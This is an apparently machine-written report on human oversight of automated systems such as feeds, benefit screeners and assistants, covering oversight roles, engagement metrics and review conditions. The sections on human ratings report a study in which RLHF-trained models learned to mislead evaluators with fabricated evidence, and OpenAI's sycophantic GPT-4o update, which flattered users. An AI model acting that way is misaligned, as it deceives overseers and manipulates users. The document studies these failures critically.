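# Human oversight of automated mediating systems: reviewers, ethicists and auditors, and who should verify that technology serves human needs

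## Systems that stand between people and machines, and the people who check them

Human oversight of automated systems means that people monitor what software does, judge whether it has gone wrong, and step in when it has. The problem is older than today's AI. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that researchers spent decades on it in aviation, nuclear power and industrial production. In those fields, the software mostly stood between a trained operator and a machine. It now also stands between a claimant and the benefits office, or between a reader and the news. Most of these people have no training and did not choose the software.

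No standard term covers all these cases, so this report uses "mediating system" as a working term for software that stands between a person and an institution, other people or a machine, and partly determines what passes between them. A telephone line does not qualify, because it carries whatever callers send through it.

The nearest official term is automated decision-making, the subject of *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions use personal data. The paper includes simple rule-based programs as well as machine learning, which seems right, since a fixed formula can refuse a claim as firmly as a neural network can. But "decision" is an awkward word for the order of posts in a feed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) use it for any output, including rankings and recommendations.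 They leave its legal meaning open, but note that the EU's Court of Justice has held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision.

Four kinds of mediating system will serve as examples, and they differ in what they hide.

A feed that ranks posts stands between a reader and other people. The reader sees the order of the posts, but not the weights that determined it or the posts ranked below where she stopped scrolling, so she has little to base a complaint on even when the ranking is bad.

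When a tool screens claims or benefits, the claimant sees a letter but cannot see which records the tool compared. The EDPS warns that people may not even know that an automated decision has been made about them. It recommends, for example, that a welfare system alert an official, and hand the case over where necessary, when income records contradict the declared income or a claimant has no documents to prove hardship. The claimant may receive the same letter whether an official took over the case or the software settled it alone.

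A dispute-resolution tool mediates between two people, such as a landlord and a tenant. Each sees the proposals they receive, but not how the software summarised their case to the other person or which settlements it never proposed.

The last kind is an assistant that carries out requests on other machines, such as filling in forms, moving money or changing files. The user sees the request and a report of the result from the same software that did the work. Yet much of the checking falls to the user. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that providers of commercial chat systems disclose that the system can make mistakes and recommend that users check what matters.

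### In the loop, on the loop, in command

People's roles around such systems are usually described with metaphors about loops. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* traces "human in the loop" to three fields: aviation, where the human must prevent unintended harm; autonomous weapons, where the human must authorise consequential actions; and machine learning, where the human's responses become material for further training. The phrase therefore covers roles as different as labelling pictures for a model and approving a military strike.

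The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), which an expert group wrote, name three approaches: human in the loop, human on the loop and human in command. In plain terms:

- Human in the loop: a person must act before the system's output takes effect.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- Human in command: a person or body supervises the system as a whole and decides when and how to use it. This is the sense that In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary, draws from the guidelines.

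The first of these definitions is stricter than the expert group's own wording because it requires a person to act, not just to be able to intervene. As *Human Agency and Oversight* reproduces that wording, "in the loop" refers to the *capability* for human intervention in every decision cycle, which the group thought neither possible nor desirable in many cases. Suppose a system announces each decision and carries it out after sixty seconds unless someone objects. The person who can object could count as in the loop under the 2019 wording, but she is on the loop under the definition above.

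Baum and Laux justify this distinction by asking what would happen if the person did nothing. If no output could take effect, the person is a "gate" and is in the loop; if the output would go ahead anyway, the person is a "switch" and is on the loop. Someone whose signature is required is therefore in the loop, even if signing has become routine. Baum and Laux argue that the human's causal role differs in kind between the two cases, whereas an older, influential scale of automation treats the difference as one of degree, putting "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the human has a limited time to veto" on neighbouring steps.

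One person can hold several of these positions at once. In a self-driving car, for example, the driver is in the loop for lane changes, which need her confirmation, and on the loop for the choice of route, which she can override. Emergency braking happens too fast for her to confirm or override, so she can at most adjust the settings beforehand.

Oversight on the loop can be further divided by timing. It is synchronous when the person can still stop the output in question, and asynchronous when she reads the logs later and can only change what the system does next. The tutors in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) are close to the asynchronous case. They read records of students' chats with an AI and give structured feedback on its answers, which the students have already had. Oversight is anticipatory when a person sets limits in advance and revises them in light of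 how the system behaves. This is the closest of the three to being "in command", but a body in command can also decide not to use the system.

Each arrangement has a drawback. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of each decision as the strongest and slowest form of control, and one that becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. Watching for exceptions keeps the system fast but depends on reviewers' vigilance, which fades. Setting objectives and reviewing aggregate results, which the book calls "over the loop" and which resembles being in command, works at any volume, but reviewers detect harm to an individual late. The book calls approval of every action "impossible by construction" for an agent that plans and acts across a long task. This is slightly overstated, since a developer could build an agent that stops at every step, but few people would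 want one.

Practitioners seem to expect that systems will stop needing human approval before they act. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), nearly all agreed that human in the loop is today's default, and many anticipated a move to human on the loop as confidence in the systems grows. An interviewee in defence surveillance was an exception, because national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions. These expectations come from people who work with the systems, but they do not show that the confidence will be deserved.

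Sources disagree about whether the move would weaken protection. *AI and Human Oversight* (2025) associates on-the-loop supervision with low-risk systems. Baum and Laux think that a well-prepared person on the loop may protect people better than a person in the loop who clicks "approve" without reading, and they interpret the EU AI Act's duty of human oversight for high-risk systems accordingly. Their argument is mainly conceptual, and empirical evidence is needed to establish how often people in each role catch errors in practice.

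### Three layers and three roles

Terms such as "human in the loop" specify a person's role in a decision, but not who should examine patterns across many decisions. Gaube and colleagues therefore divide oversight into at least three layers, in a framework that came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany.

In *real-time oversight*, a person halts, changes or overrides a single output before it does harm, as when a radiologist corrects an error in an AI-written report on a patient. *Systemic oversight* covers the system's behaviour over days or weeks, and people fix problems by retraining or redesigning the system, or by changing the task and the organisation around it. *Compliance oversight* enforces regulations and contracts, as when a hospital compliance officer uses patient reports to order retraining. People in every layer repeat the same steps of monitoring, assessing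 risk, deciding and intervening, and they can pass a problem to someone in another layer.

Their hiring example shows why one layer of oversight is not enough. An AI scores applicants from recorded interviews. Its transcription module makes more mistakes when the sound is poor, and still more when the applicant's first language is not English. These mistakes can lower the score. A hiring manager who gets a warning about one garbled transcript can ignore the score and assess that applicant herself. She cannot tell from one transcript that a whole group is losing points, but a technician who monitors scores by subgroup can see the pattern and stop the module. A compliance officer then judges whether the reported pattern is a fairness problem.

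The framework is a proposal that has been only lightly tested. Groups of the paper's co-authors filled in a template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and radiology, and found that doing so exposed gaps. In the hiring case, two designated overseers might each have left a problem to the other. Nobody has yet measured whether organisations that use the framework do less harm. Baum and Laux recommend much the same layers, but both also helped write the framework, so this is not independent support.

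Three roles recur in arguments about who should check mediating systems. A reviewer checks individual outputs or decisions and can change them. An ethicist, who may be one person or a board, judges a system's aims, design and trade-offs. An auditor tests a system or an organisation against stated criteria and reports a conclusion.

| Role | What they examine | When | With what power | Nearest layer |
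|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | One output or decision | Before it takes effect, or on complaint | Can change or stop it | Real-time |
| Ethicist | Aims, design, acceptable trade-offs | Before launch and at major changes | Usually advice; a veto only if the organisation grants one | None; systemic comes closest |
| Auditor | A system or organisation, against stated criteria | On a schedule or after an incident | Reports a conclusion; others must act on it | Compliance, partly systemic |

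In several places, the layers match the three roles only loosely. No layer includes a role for an ethicist. Gaube and colleagues count judgements about justice and fairness as part of oversight, and they mention that an organisation needs ethics expertise to fill in the template, but none of their layers covers whether the system's goal is a good one. Their systemic layer belongs largely to developers, safety engineers and senior clinicians, who fall outside the three roles.

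The paper splits auditing between two layers, compliance and systemic. Its main text describes compliance oversight as monitoring "in real-time", which doesn't sound much like an audit, but in its worked examples for air traffic control and radiology, compliance officers, audit teams or regulators carry out scheduled audits. Audit reports also appear in the systemic layer of the radiology example. People in the compliance layer can suspend a system or withdraw its certificate, while an auditor, as the table defines the role, can do neither. A regulator that both tests and punishes is an auditor with an added enforcement power.

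Finally, one person can hold more than one of these roles. The radiologist who uses the AI tool also oversees it in real time. Baum and Laux accept that this is sometimes unavoidable but see a conflict, because someone who has to keep a process moving loses some of the distance needed to criticise it. One of their remedies is to put a structurally independent overseer in another layer.

### A city housing office

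In a hypothetical example, a city housing office runs an assistant that handles 10,000 requests a month from tenants and people looking for a home. The assistant answers some requests itself, such as questions about which documents an application needs. It ranks others, such as repair requests and applications for a flat, in a queue for staff. It passes a few straight to staff because they look urgent or do not fit any category.

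The office could put a person in the loop for every request, but at three minutes each, the reading alone would take 500 hours a month, or roughly three full-time posts. So, as most offices would, it requires a person to act on only some requests. When the assistant passes a request on, a caseworker is in the loop, because nothing happens until she acts. When the assistant sends an answer by itself, staff are on the loop at best, and only if somebody reads the logs.

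The housing queue is harder to classify. A caseworker must sign every allocation of a flat, so she is in the loop for allocations. But the software's ordering of the queue takes effect without her approval, and if she works from the top and never reaches the bottom, that ordering determines who is left waiting.

A tenant might write, in uncertain English, that there is "water in the wall near the light", and the assistant might file this as damp and rank it low. A *reviewer* who opens the request sees a possible electrical danger and moves it up. Her check is only as good as her reading of that one case, and she can make it only if the case reaches her, which the assistant largely controls.

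An *ethicist* would ask whether the queue should favour the people who have waited longest or those in the worst conditions, and whether the number of requests closed per day is a sensible target, since a quick wrong answer also closes a request. She might also ask which kinds of request the assistant should never answer alone, and what happens to tenants who cannot describe their problem in writing. These questions are worth asking even if the assistant is doing exactly what the office ordered.

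An *auditor* would take the office's written rules as given and test whether the assistant follows them, using a sample from all three streams that includes answers no staff member saw. She might find that the assistant puts messages in uncertain English low in the queue more often than equally urgent messages in fluent English. She would report this to the city council, but by then the tenant with the wet wall might have waited for months.

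### Competence and independence

It matters who fills these roles. Competence is a checker's measured ability to find faults and judge them correctly under working conditions. Independence is a checker's freedom to reach and publish a finding without suffering a loss imposed by the party being checked. A checker can have either one without the other, although people often treat them as one quality when they use the phrase "independent expert".

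Suppose the housing office asks the engineer who built the ranking to check it. She is competent, and in trials with planted errors she finds nearly all of them, faster than anyone else. But she is not independent, because she works for the supplier, whose contract is up for renewal, and she could lose her job over a damaging report. Suppose the office instead asks a retired judge from another city. She is independent, with no tie to the office or the supplier and nothing to lose by criticising them, so she would be free to publish any faults she found. But she lacks the competence to find them. She has never worked with system logs, looks only at the cases the office selects for her, and accepts the assistant's explanations of its rankings without question.

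A third party, meaning a checker who neither builds nor operates the system, is not necessarily independent or competent. The supplier may pay the checker's fee. An outside evaluator who moves into the supplier's offices to learn the system may become more competent but also come to depend on the supplier's goodwill.

A checker can also depend on the system itself. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who oversees an early-warning system in intensive care and, after long use, has learned to see danger in patients the way the system's models do. Nobody is pressuring her, so she is still independent by the definition above. But her competence has suffered, because she is now likely to miss what the system misses.

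The two properties can also conflict over access, as they did in the UK in 2020. The exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. The EDPS recounts that the Royal Statistical Society had offered to help review the algorithm but faced non-disclosure agreements and limited engagement. Statisticians who signed would have gained more access to the system but lost some of their freedom to say what they found. Ofqual did have an external advisory group, but it had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

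## What it means for such a system to serve human needs

Even a competent and independent checker needs to know what to look for. The assistant in the housing example could follow all the office's rules and still leave tenants waiting for repairs. Somebody has to decide what counts as serving those tenants. There are at least four candidates: what people choose, what they say they want, what they endorse on reflection, and what is good for them.

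*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) gives a longer list of things a developer might align an AI system with: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what their behaviour suggests they prefer), informed preferences, interests, and values. Three of the four standards match items on this list: revealed preferences, informed preferences, and interests. The remaining standard, what people say they want, matters because many companies now collect it in surveys.

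### One feed, four verdicts

Suppose a woman opens a social media feed forty times a day and regrets it most evenings.

A user's behavior doesn't reliably show whether a feed serves her needs. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) points out that a person may click on a link without benefiting from it or expressing her values. Gabriel adds that people choose things that harm them, sometimes because they are addicted. Operators like to judge a feed by whether users open it, scroll, tap and come back the next morning because this evidence costs little to collect and covers every user.

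What a user says she wants depends on the question. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes surveys about a single item ("Is this post worth your time?") from surveys about the platform as a whole. Asked about single posts, she might say yes to her friends' photographs and no to political quarrels. Those answers would suggest that much of the feed's content is worth her time but that the mix should be better. If she regretted visiting the feed forty times, she would say so only if somebody asked about the visits.

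If a user had a record of her week and a quiet hour to think about it, she might decide that five visits a day to her feed are plenty. Judged by what she would want if she were well informed and thinking clearly, a feed that draws her back more often fails, even if she wanted to see every post on it. Evidence of what she would want is much harder to get, because no log records it. Someone has to correct the preferences she actually shows, and the correction may be wrong.

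To judge what is good for a user, a checker would have to look at her life outside the app. Suppose she scrolls at two in the morning and sleeps badly, but her feed also includes a support group for parents of children with her son's illness. If she reflected on this while tired and rather ashamed, she would quit the app entirely and lose the group. A checker concerned with her well-being would want to keep the group and end the night-time scrolling. Gabriel thinks people disagree less about well-being than one might expect, since most accounts include health, security and relationships. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh her sleep against the companionship she gets from the group.

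These standards concern only the user. Gabriel then turns to values, partly because an action can be in one person's interest and still wrong another, as theft can. A ranking may likewise please every reader but be bad for the people they read about.

### Why an operator's own measure is not enough

Operators usually have figures to show that people are happy with their system. There is a general argument against accepting them as proof:

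1. The operator tunes the system to a measure.
2. The measure departs from what people need.
3. The operator gains when the measure rises.

If all three hold, a good score shows that the tuning worked, and the operator has little reason to look further.

The first premise is largely true of feeds. Cunningham and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with participants from seven large platforms, report that most such platforms rank mainly by predicted engagement, such as clicks, likes, comments and viewing time. The core of the formula is typically a weighted sum of these predictions, but the formula often has hundreds of further terms, including scores for the quality of a post. Five of the seven platforms also already used surveys about single items. Operators therefore tune feeds to many measures, and critics who mention only clicks oversimplify how the ranking works.

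For the second premise, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model how the gap can arise even when the operator only wants users to be happy. They compare the operator to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, when the guest was hoping someone would take it away.

In the model, a user has an impulsive side and a forward-looking side. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the forward-looking side still wants more. Once it has had enough, further posts are worth nothing to it. There is also a probability *p* that a post catches the impulsive side, and then the user moves on to the next post regardless. Each post costs her time worth *W*, and gives her *v* on average for as long as she still wants more. It follows that her expected net gain from a session is

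$$\frac{v-W}{1-q} \;-\; W\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

The first term is her gain from the posts she wanted, and the second is the time she loses on posts after she has had enough.

As a made-up example, let *W* be 1, *v* 1.5 and *q* 0.9, so that she wants ten posts on average. If *p* is 0.5, she reads 11 posts and comes out 4 units ahead. If the operator finds more gripping posts and *p* rises to 0.8, she reads 14 and comes out only 1 ahead. At 0.9 she would read 19 and lose 4, so if she expects this she stops opening the app. Until she quits, the operator sees only longer sessions. Sessions would also lengthen if the posts got better and she wanted more of them, and an operator who sees only session length cannot tell the difference.

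In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) looked for this gap in practice on Twitter, which at the time ranked tweets using predictions of ten kinds of engagement. In February 2023 they recruited 806 US users and used a browser extension to collect the top ten tweets in each person's ranked feed. They also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants answered questions about all these tweets in random order. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which left them less room to pick convenient results.

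The audit reported differences in standard deviations (SD), where 0.2 usually counts as small and 0.5 as medium. Compared with the newest tweets, the ranked ones expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24 SD). Readers also felt worse about that side after reading them (0.17 SD). When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, people rated the ranked tweets very slightly higher overall (0.06 SD), but rated the ranked political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spend more time on the ranked feed. People's stated preferences therefore mildly matched their behaviour for the feed as a whole, but conflicted with it for political tweets. The audit supports the second premise, but less broadly than the usual complaints about social media would suggest.

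Milli and colleagues also re-sorted each person's roughly twenty tweets by what that person said they wanted. The result was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the drop in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so stated wishes can be one-sided too. A platform with millions of posts to choose from might do better, since this pool was tiny and the ranking had already picked half of it. The participants were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users overall, and they gave quick answers about tweets rather than considered judgments.

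*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) came somewhat closer to the reflective standard by asking users of X (formerly Twitter) about their values, such as caring or tradition. The researchers collected the feeds of 715 US users in autumn 2024 and had a language model label the values each post expressed. People followed accounts that broadly matched their own values (an average rank correlation of 0.30), but the values the ranking promoted correlated negatively with theirs (−0.15). The mismatch was stronger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a replication it disappeared for Republicans.

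Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are the cause. People often reply to posts they object to, and X's ranking has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. The researchers have not tested this causally, and their data on individual engagement covered only 149 people. A person can also value caring without wanting to read about it all day, so a negative correlation between her values and her feed is a reason to look closer but would not by itself prove that the feed serves her badly.

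The gap seems to narrow when operators measure over longer periods. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment in which Facebook removed some of the quality terms from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. YouTube's watch time fell 0.5% in the three weeks after it demoted "trashy" videos, but had more than recovered by three months. Ranking can also be better than a chronological feed. When Facebook gave some users a mostly chronological feed in 2020, the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70%, probably because the normal ranking included quality scores.

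Whether users are still around in two years is a better measure for an operator than this week's clicks, but it would still count the woman with forty visits a day as one of the happiest customers. Well-being itself is hard to measure. According to Cunningham and colleagues, changes to ranking seldom affect it enough for a typical experiment to detect. This could mean the effects are small or the experiments are too weak.

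The third premise is easiest to establish for platforms funded by advertising. Their business models rely on capturing attention, according to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*. The premise is less obvious for a city housing office, which earns nothing from longer sessions, although its managers may like to show the council a rising number of closed requests. The long-run experiments also suggest that a platform's interests and its users' sometimes coincide. But the argument doesn't need this premise, because the operator in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has no selfish motive and still makes an error. A selfish motive mainly makes it less likely that anyone inside the organization will look for the error.

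A good score on a measure that the operator tuned for is weak evidence that the system serves people, though it is not evidence that the system harms them. An outside checker's preferred measure would also lose its value once operators began tuning for it, so checkers need some evidence that operators did not use to build the system.

### When people rate the answers

One remedy is to ask people for their judgement instead of counting clicks. Developers of language models do this through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, and the developer trains a second model to predict such ratings, then adjusts the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted ratings. The developer wants correct answers, but this method rewards answers that look correct to a person who may have only a few minutes to check them.

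Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, using models that are small and old by today's standards. One model answered two-choice questions about long passages and argued for its choices, and 35 freelance evaluators had three minutes to judge each answer. Another wrote programs, and ten students had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. The evaluators earned more when they judged correctly.

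After RLHF, the share of outputs that evaluators approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the share that were correct barely changed. Evaluators also became worse at spotting errors. On the reading questions, they accepted 41% of the wrong answers before RLHF and 65% afterwards. With a different reward model, trained on general chat preferences, the rate rose from 47% to 70%. For programs, the share of wrong outputs they accepted rose by 18 points. Although nobody had trained them to mislead, the models had learned to produce wrong outputs that are hard to detect, such as answers supported by invented evidence from the passage, or less readable programs that passed the evaluators' own simple tests.

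Two features of the design limit how far these results generalize. Evaluators with more time would probably have caught more errors. In the programming half, the researchers had too few human ratings to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests available. They chose this because their evaluators also wrote mostly simple tests, but it builds reliance on simple tests into the experiment.

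OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began releasing the update on 24 April 2025 and started to withdraw it four days later. At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT every week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

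Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. It believes the changes together weakened the main signal, which had been keeping flattery in check. Before the launch, the new version did well in standard tests and in an A/B test with a small number of users, but some of the company's expert testers said it felt slightly off. No launch test measured sycophancy, so the testers had no figures to support their concern. OpenAI went ahead because the test results were good, a decision it has since described as "the wrong call".

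The A/B test was poorly suited to catching the fault. OpenAI lists thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback among the metrics of its A/B tests, and it had just added the same kind of feedback to the model's training. A model that gains approval by agreeing with people will do well in both training and testing. The testers' impressions had the advantage of not depending on this feedback.

The testers were right in this case, but one case doesn't show that testers' impressions are reliable in general. OpenAI does not report how often its testers feel uneasy about a model that turns out to be fine. It also gives no figures for the A/B test and describes its explanation as an early assessment. The episode fits the direction of the effect that Wen and colleagues found, but it cannot confirm the size because it concerns agreeableness, not wrong answers. OpenAI promised afterwards to let concerns of this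 kind block a launch even when A/B tests look good.

### A mediator that people preferred

People sometimes rate a system highly and may well be right to. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) introduces the Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, which helps a small group find a statement that all its members can endorse. Each member privately writes an opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafts many candidate statements, a second model predicts how each member would rank them, and a simulated election picks the winner. The members then criticise the winning statement, and the system revises it.

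To compare the machine with people, the researchers formed 75 groups of six UK residents and made one member of each group the mediator. The mediators received training and a bonus for every statement their group preferred. The groups preferred the machine's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. However, the mediators were amateurs and wrote shorter statements than the machine's (105 words on average against 126). Length affected the ratings, but people still endorsed the machine's statements more after the researchers corrected for it.

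Opinions also moved closer together in further groups that used only the machine. In one set, the share of discussions in which everybody was on the same side rose from 23% to 39%. Groups that only read one another's opinions did not converge. But opinions converged similarly when a human mediator's statement beat the machine's, so the procedure may have caused the convergence, rather than the AI.

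The developers had trained the machine to win endorsement, so the 56% does not show whether its statements were good. Tessler and colleagues also asked 155 outsiders to rate the statements. These raters found the machine's clearer and more informative. They saw no significant difference in whether the statements fairly summarised the group's opinions or included the minority view, although the paper's one-page summary lists "perceived fairness" among the machine's advantages. An analysis of the texts is more reassuring. Minorities made up 29% of a group on average, and their opinions carried a weight of about 36% in the revised statements, which would not happen if the system simply flattered the majority.

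Participants' ratings of a statement do not show whether it is true. The machine does not check facts, so a misinformed group can strongly endorse a misinformed statement. If a landlord and a tenant used such a tool to settle a dispute, both might give the settlement top marks even though the tenant had signed away a right she didn't know she had. Ratings also leave out what people gain from arguing face to face. Communications of the ACM's *Computation and Deliberation* makes this criticism, and Tessler and colleagues concede that their method may lose the chance to build relationships. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* notes that relatively little empirical work has examined how well language models do such tasks.

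### Is it paternalism to look past people's choices?

If neither clicks nor ratings are enough to certify a system, a checker has to ask what people would endorse on reflection or what is good for them. Many people will object to this, with some justification. The woman with the feed is an adult, and nobody made her open it forty times. As Milli and colleagues acknowledge, economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say, because survey answers may not predict behaviour or may reflect what respondents think the researcher wants to hear. Plenty of people say they want documentaries and then watch something else. A board that declares a popular feed bad for its users may just be presenting its own tastes as their needs, and it is debatable whether ethicists judge such questions better than anyone else.

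Kleinberg and colleagues' model suggests a reply. They treat the forward-looking side's preferences as the person's actual preferences, so a checker who acts on the woman's regret is taking her side against her own impulses. The remedy need not be drastic. Their sensible host still keeps some chips in the house and doesn't restrict the salad, and a platform could switch off autoplay or suggest a break only for content that people tend to regret. The operator of a feed also can't avoid influencing people's choices, because it has to put some post at the top.

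I think this reply works for regret, but it has a gap. —

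## When a human review counts as a real review

Organisations that face complaints about a mediating system often reply that a person signs off its decisions. A signature shows that someone was involved, but not that she had the power to change the decision or knew enough to see when she should. The difference matters legally because EU law restricts serious decisions made by software alone, so organisations have a strong incentive to show that a human made theirs.

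### What a reviewer needs

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk. They argue that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions:

- Causal power: she can make a real difference to the system or its effects.
- Epistemic access: she knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and what would reduce it.
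- Self-control: she can decide on an action and carry it out.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to do the job properly.

Suppose four caseworkers at the housing office check the assistant's refusals of applications for a flat, and each lacks exactly one of these.

Amira has no causal power over the outcome. She reads the whole file, notices that the assistant has counted a pension twice, and overturns the refusal. The software accepts her change but restores the refusal overnight. Sterz and colleagues call this a pseudo-option, like a broken stop button.

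Bruno can permanently overturn any refusal, but he has no epistemic access because his screen shows only a name, a score and a recommendation. Without the documents behind the score, he would have to guess whether a refusal was right.

Clara lacks self-control, though she is not to blame. She has the file and the authority, and she cares about the applicants. But she has been reading refusals since six in the morning, nearly all of them correct, and she no longer takes in what is on the page. Sterz and colleagues count dull work as a cause of lost self-control if it would make a normal person's mind wander.

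Dev does not have fitting intentions. He sees the mistake and could correct it in a minute. But his manager counts closed cases and wants a written explanation for every overturned refusal, so Dev signs off on the refusal.

When human review fails in practice, it usually fails for more than one reason. Between 2014 and 2019, Polish employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could officially override it, but according to the EDPS some local managers discouraged or prohibited this. The advisers also had heavy workloads and too little training, so restoring their authority would not have been enough to make their reviews effective.

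In 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while its safety driver was reportedly watching a television show on her phone. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) point out in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* that the car had driven for 19 minutes without needing her and first warned her 0.2 seconds before the impact. A driver watching the road might have seen the pedestrian, but the design gave a distracted driver no time to react.

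Reviewers' intentions can depend as much on their employer as on themselves. Australia's Robodebt scheme (2016–2019) compared welfare recipients' declared income with tax records and sent debt notices when the two differed. The EDPS reports that many employees processed these notices without proper review, under targets that prioritized the number of notices over their accuracy.

The conditions may also affect one another. In an experiment in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Compared with those who had a meaningful choice, participants without one saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash and felt less knowledgeable. These results describe only how participants felt, but a reviewer like Amira might plausibly read the files less closely once she learned that her corrections vanish overnight.

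The four conditions are hard to refute because of how they are defined. Sterz and colleagues count a person's knowledge as sufficient if she knows enough to achieve her objectives, so whenever an alert, well-meaning reviewer with full authority misses an error, one can conclude that she didn't know enough. They also don't say how effective a reviewer must be in a given setting, and they did not test the conditions on real reviewers. The list is more useful for finding out why a review failed, or what to fix before one starts, than for certifying that a review is good.

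### How much a reviewer's answer can change

The four conditions describe a person and her circumstances, whereas Chiodo and colleagues look at how far a person's input can alter what the software computes. They use the model of an oracle machine, a theoretical computer that can pause, query an outside source (here, the human) and use the answer.

A question to her is a "real query" only if her possible answers can lead to at least two different outputs. Stopping the machine does not count as an output. If *m*(*x*) is what the software produces from a case *x*, and *h* is what the person makes of the material she receives, there are three main arrangements:

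- Trivial monitoring: the person can only let the software finish or stop it. The result is *m*(*x*) or nothing.
- Endpoint action: the software does its work and then puts one real query to her. Her answer is the result, *h*(*m*(*x*)).
- Involved interaction: the software and the person take turns. There is more than one real query, and nobody fixes the number in advance.

A route planner can work in any of these ways. It can offer a driver a single route to accept or reject. It can offer several, such as the fastest and the most fuel-efficient, and let her choose. Or she can tell it she wants to visit her brother, and it can ask when she is travelling and what she needs to bring, then perhaps suggest the train.

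In computability theory, endpoint action corresponds to a *many-one reduction*, in which a single question at the end settles the problem. Involved interaction corresponds to a *Turing reduction*, which allows any number of questions along the way. With the same source of answers, a machine can solve more problems by Turing reduction than by many-one reduction. Chiodo and colleagues infer that involved interaction makes the fullest use of what a given person knows. They want the law to push companies to adopt at least endpoint action and, ideally, involved interaction.

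This inference is weaker for people than for oracles, because people get tired. Twenty yes-or-no questions in a fixed series are, in theory, roughly equivalent to one choice from a list of 2²⁰ (about a million) options. Chiodo and colleagues concede that no human could manage such a list, and that software can send a person a real query that needs no judgement, such as "What is 1+1?"

One of their examples shows that giving people a decisive role does little to guarantee an effective review. When fire broke out at Notre-Dame in Paris in April 2019, the alarm system sent the monitoring office the word "fire" without an exact location. People then had to decide whether to call the fire brigade, which makes this an endpoint action. The employee on duty was on his third day in the job, and the guard he sent to look climbed to the attic of the wrong building. They called the brigade more than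 30 minutes after the first alarm.

The formal account adds a first step, which is to list every answer the reviewer could have given and what would have happened after each. This comes before asking whether she was alert or well trained. If she had only one possible answer besides "stop", she had no say in the content of the decision.

An official who can only sign or decline to sign is a "gate" in Baum and Laux's terms, which means she is in the loop. She is also a trivial monitor on the formal account. Both descriptions are correct, but an organisation that gives only the first overstates her role.

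"Trivial" is an unfortunate word for a veto, though, and Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that a gatekeeper can be crucial for safety. A veto's value depends on what the software is about to do. Vetoing an arrest protects the suspect completely, but vetoing the refusal of a benefit still leaves the claimant without money until somebody makes a new decision.

Chiodo and colleagues also argue that involved interaction has an unavoidable drawback. The more often the software and the person take turns, the harder it becomes to tell who caused a bad result. A log would show what each contributed, but to find out whether one of the person's answers made the difference, an investigator would have to change that answer, rerun the software and guess how the person would have replied to any new questions. An investigator can still sometimes assign blame, because some errors are obvious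 from the log.

### Article 22 and the credit score

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal effects on them or affect them in a similarly significant way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent.

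Human review matters at two points under this article. If a person really takes part before the decision, the decision is not solely automated, and the restriction does not apply. If nobody does and the organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the affected person obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision. The article does not define what counts as really taking part. Under 2018 guidelines cited by Chiodo and colleagues, oversight should be "meaningful", but that word also needs explaining.

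The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) considered a decision in which a human institution took the last step. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA had supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to erase entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method but called the details a trade secret. It added that its business partners, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

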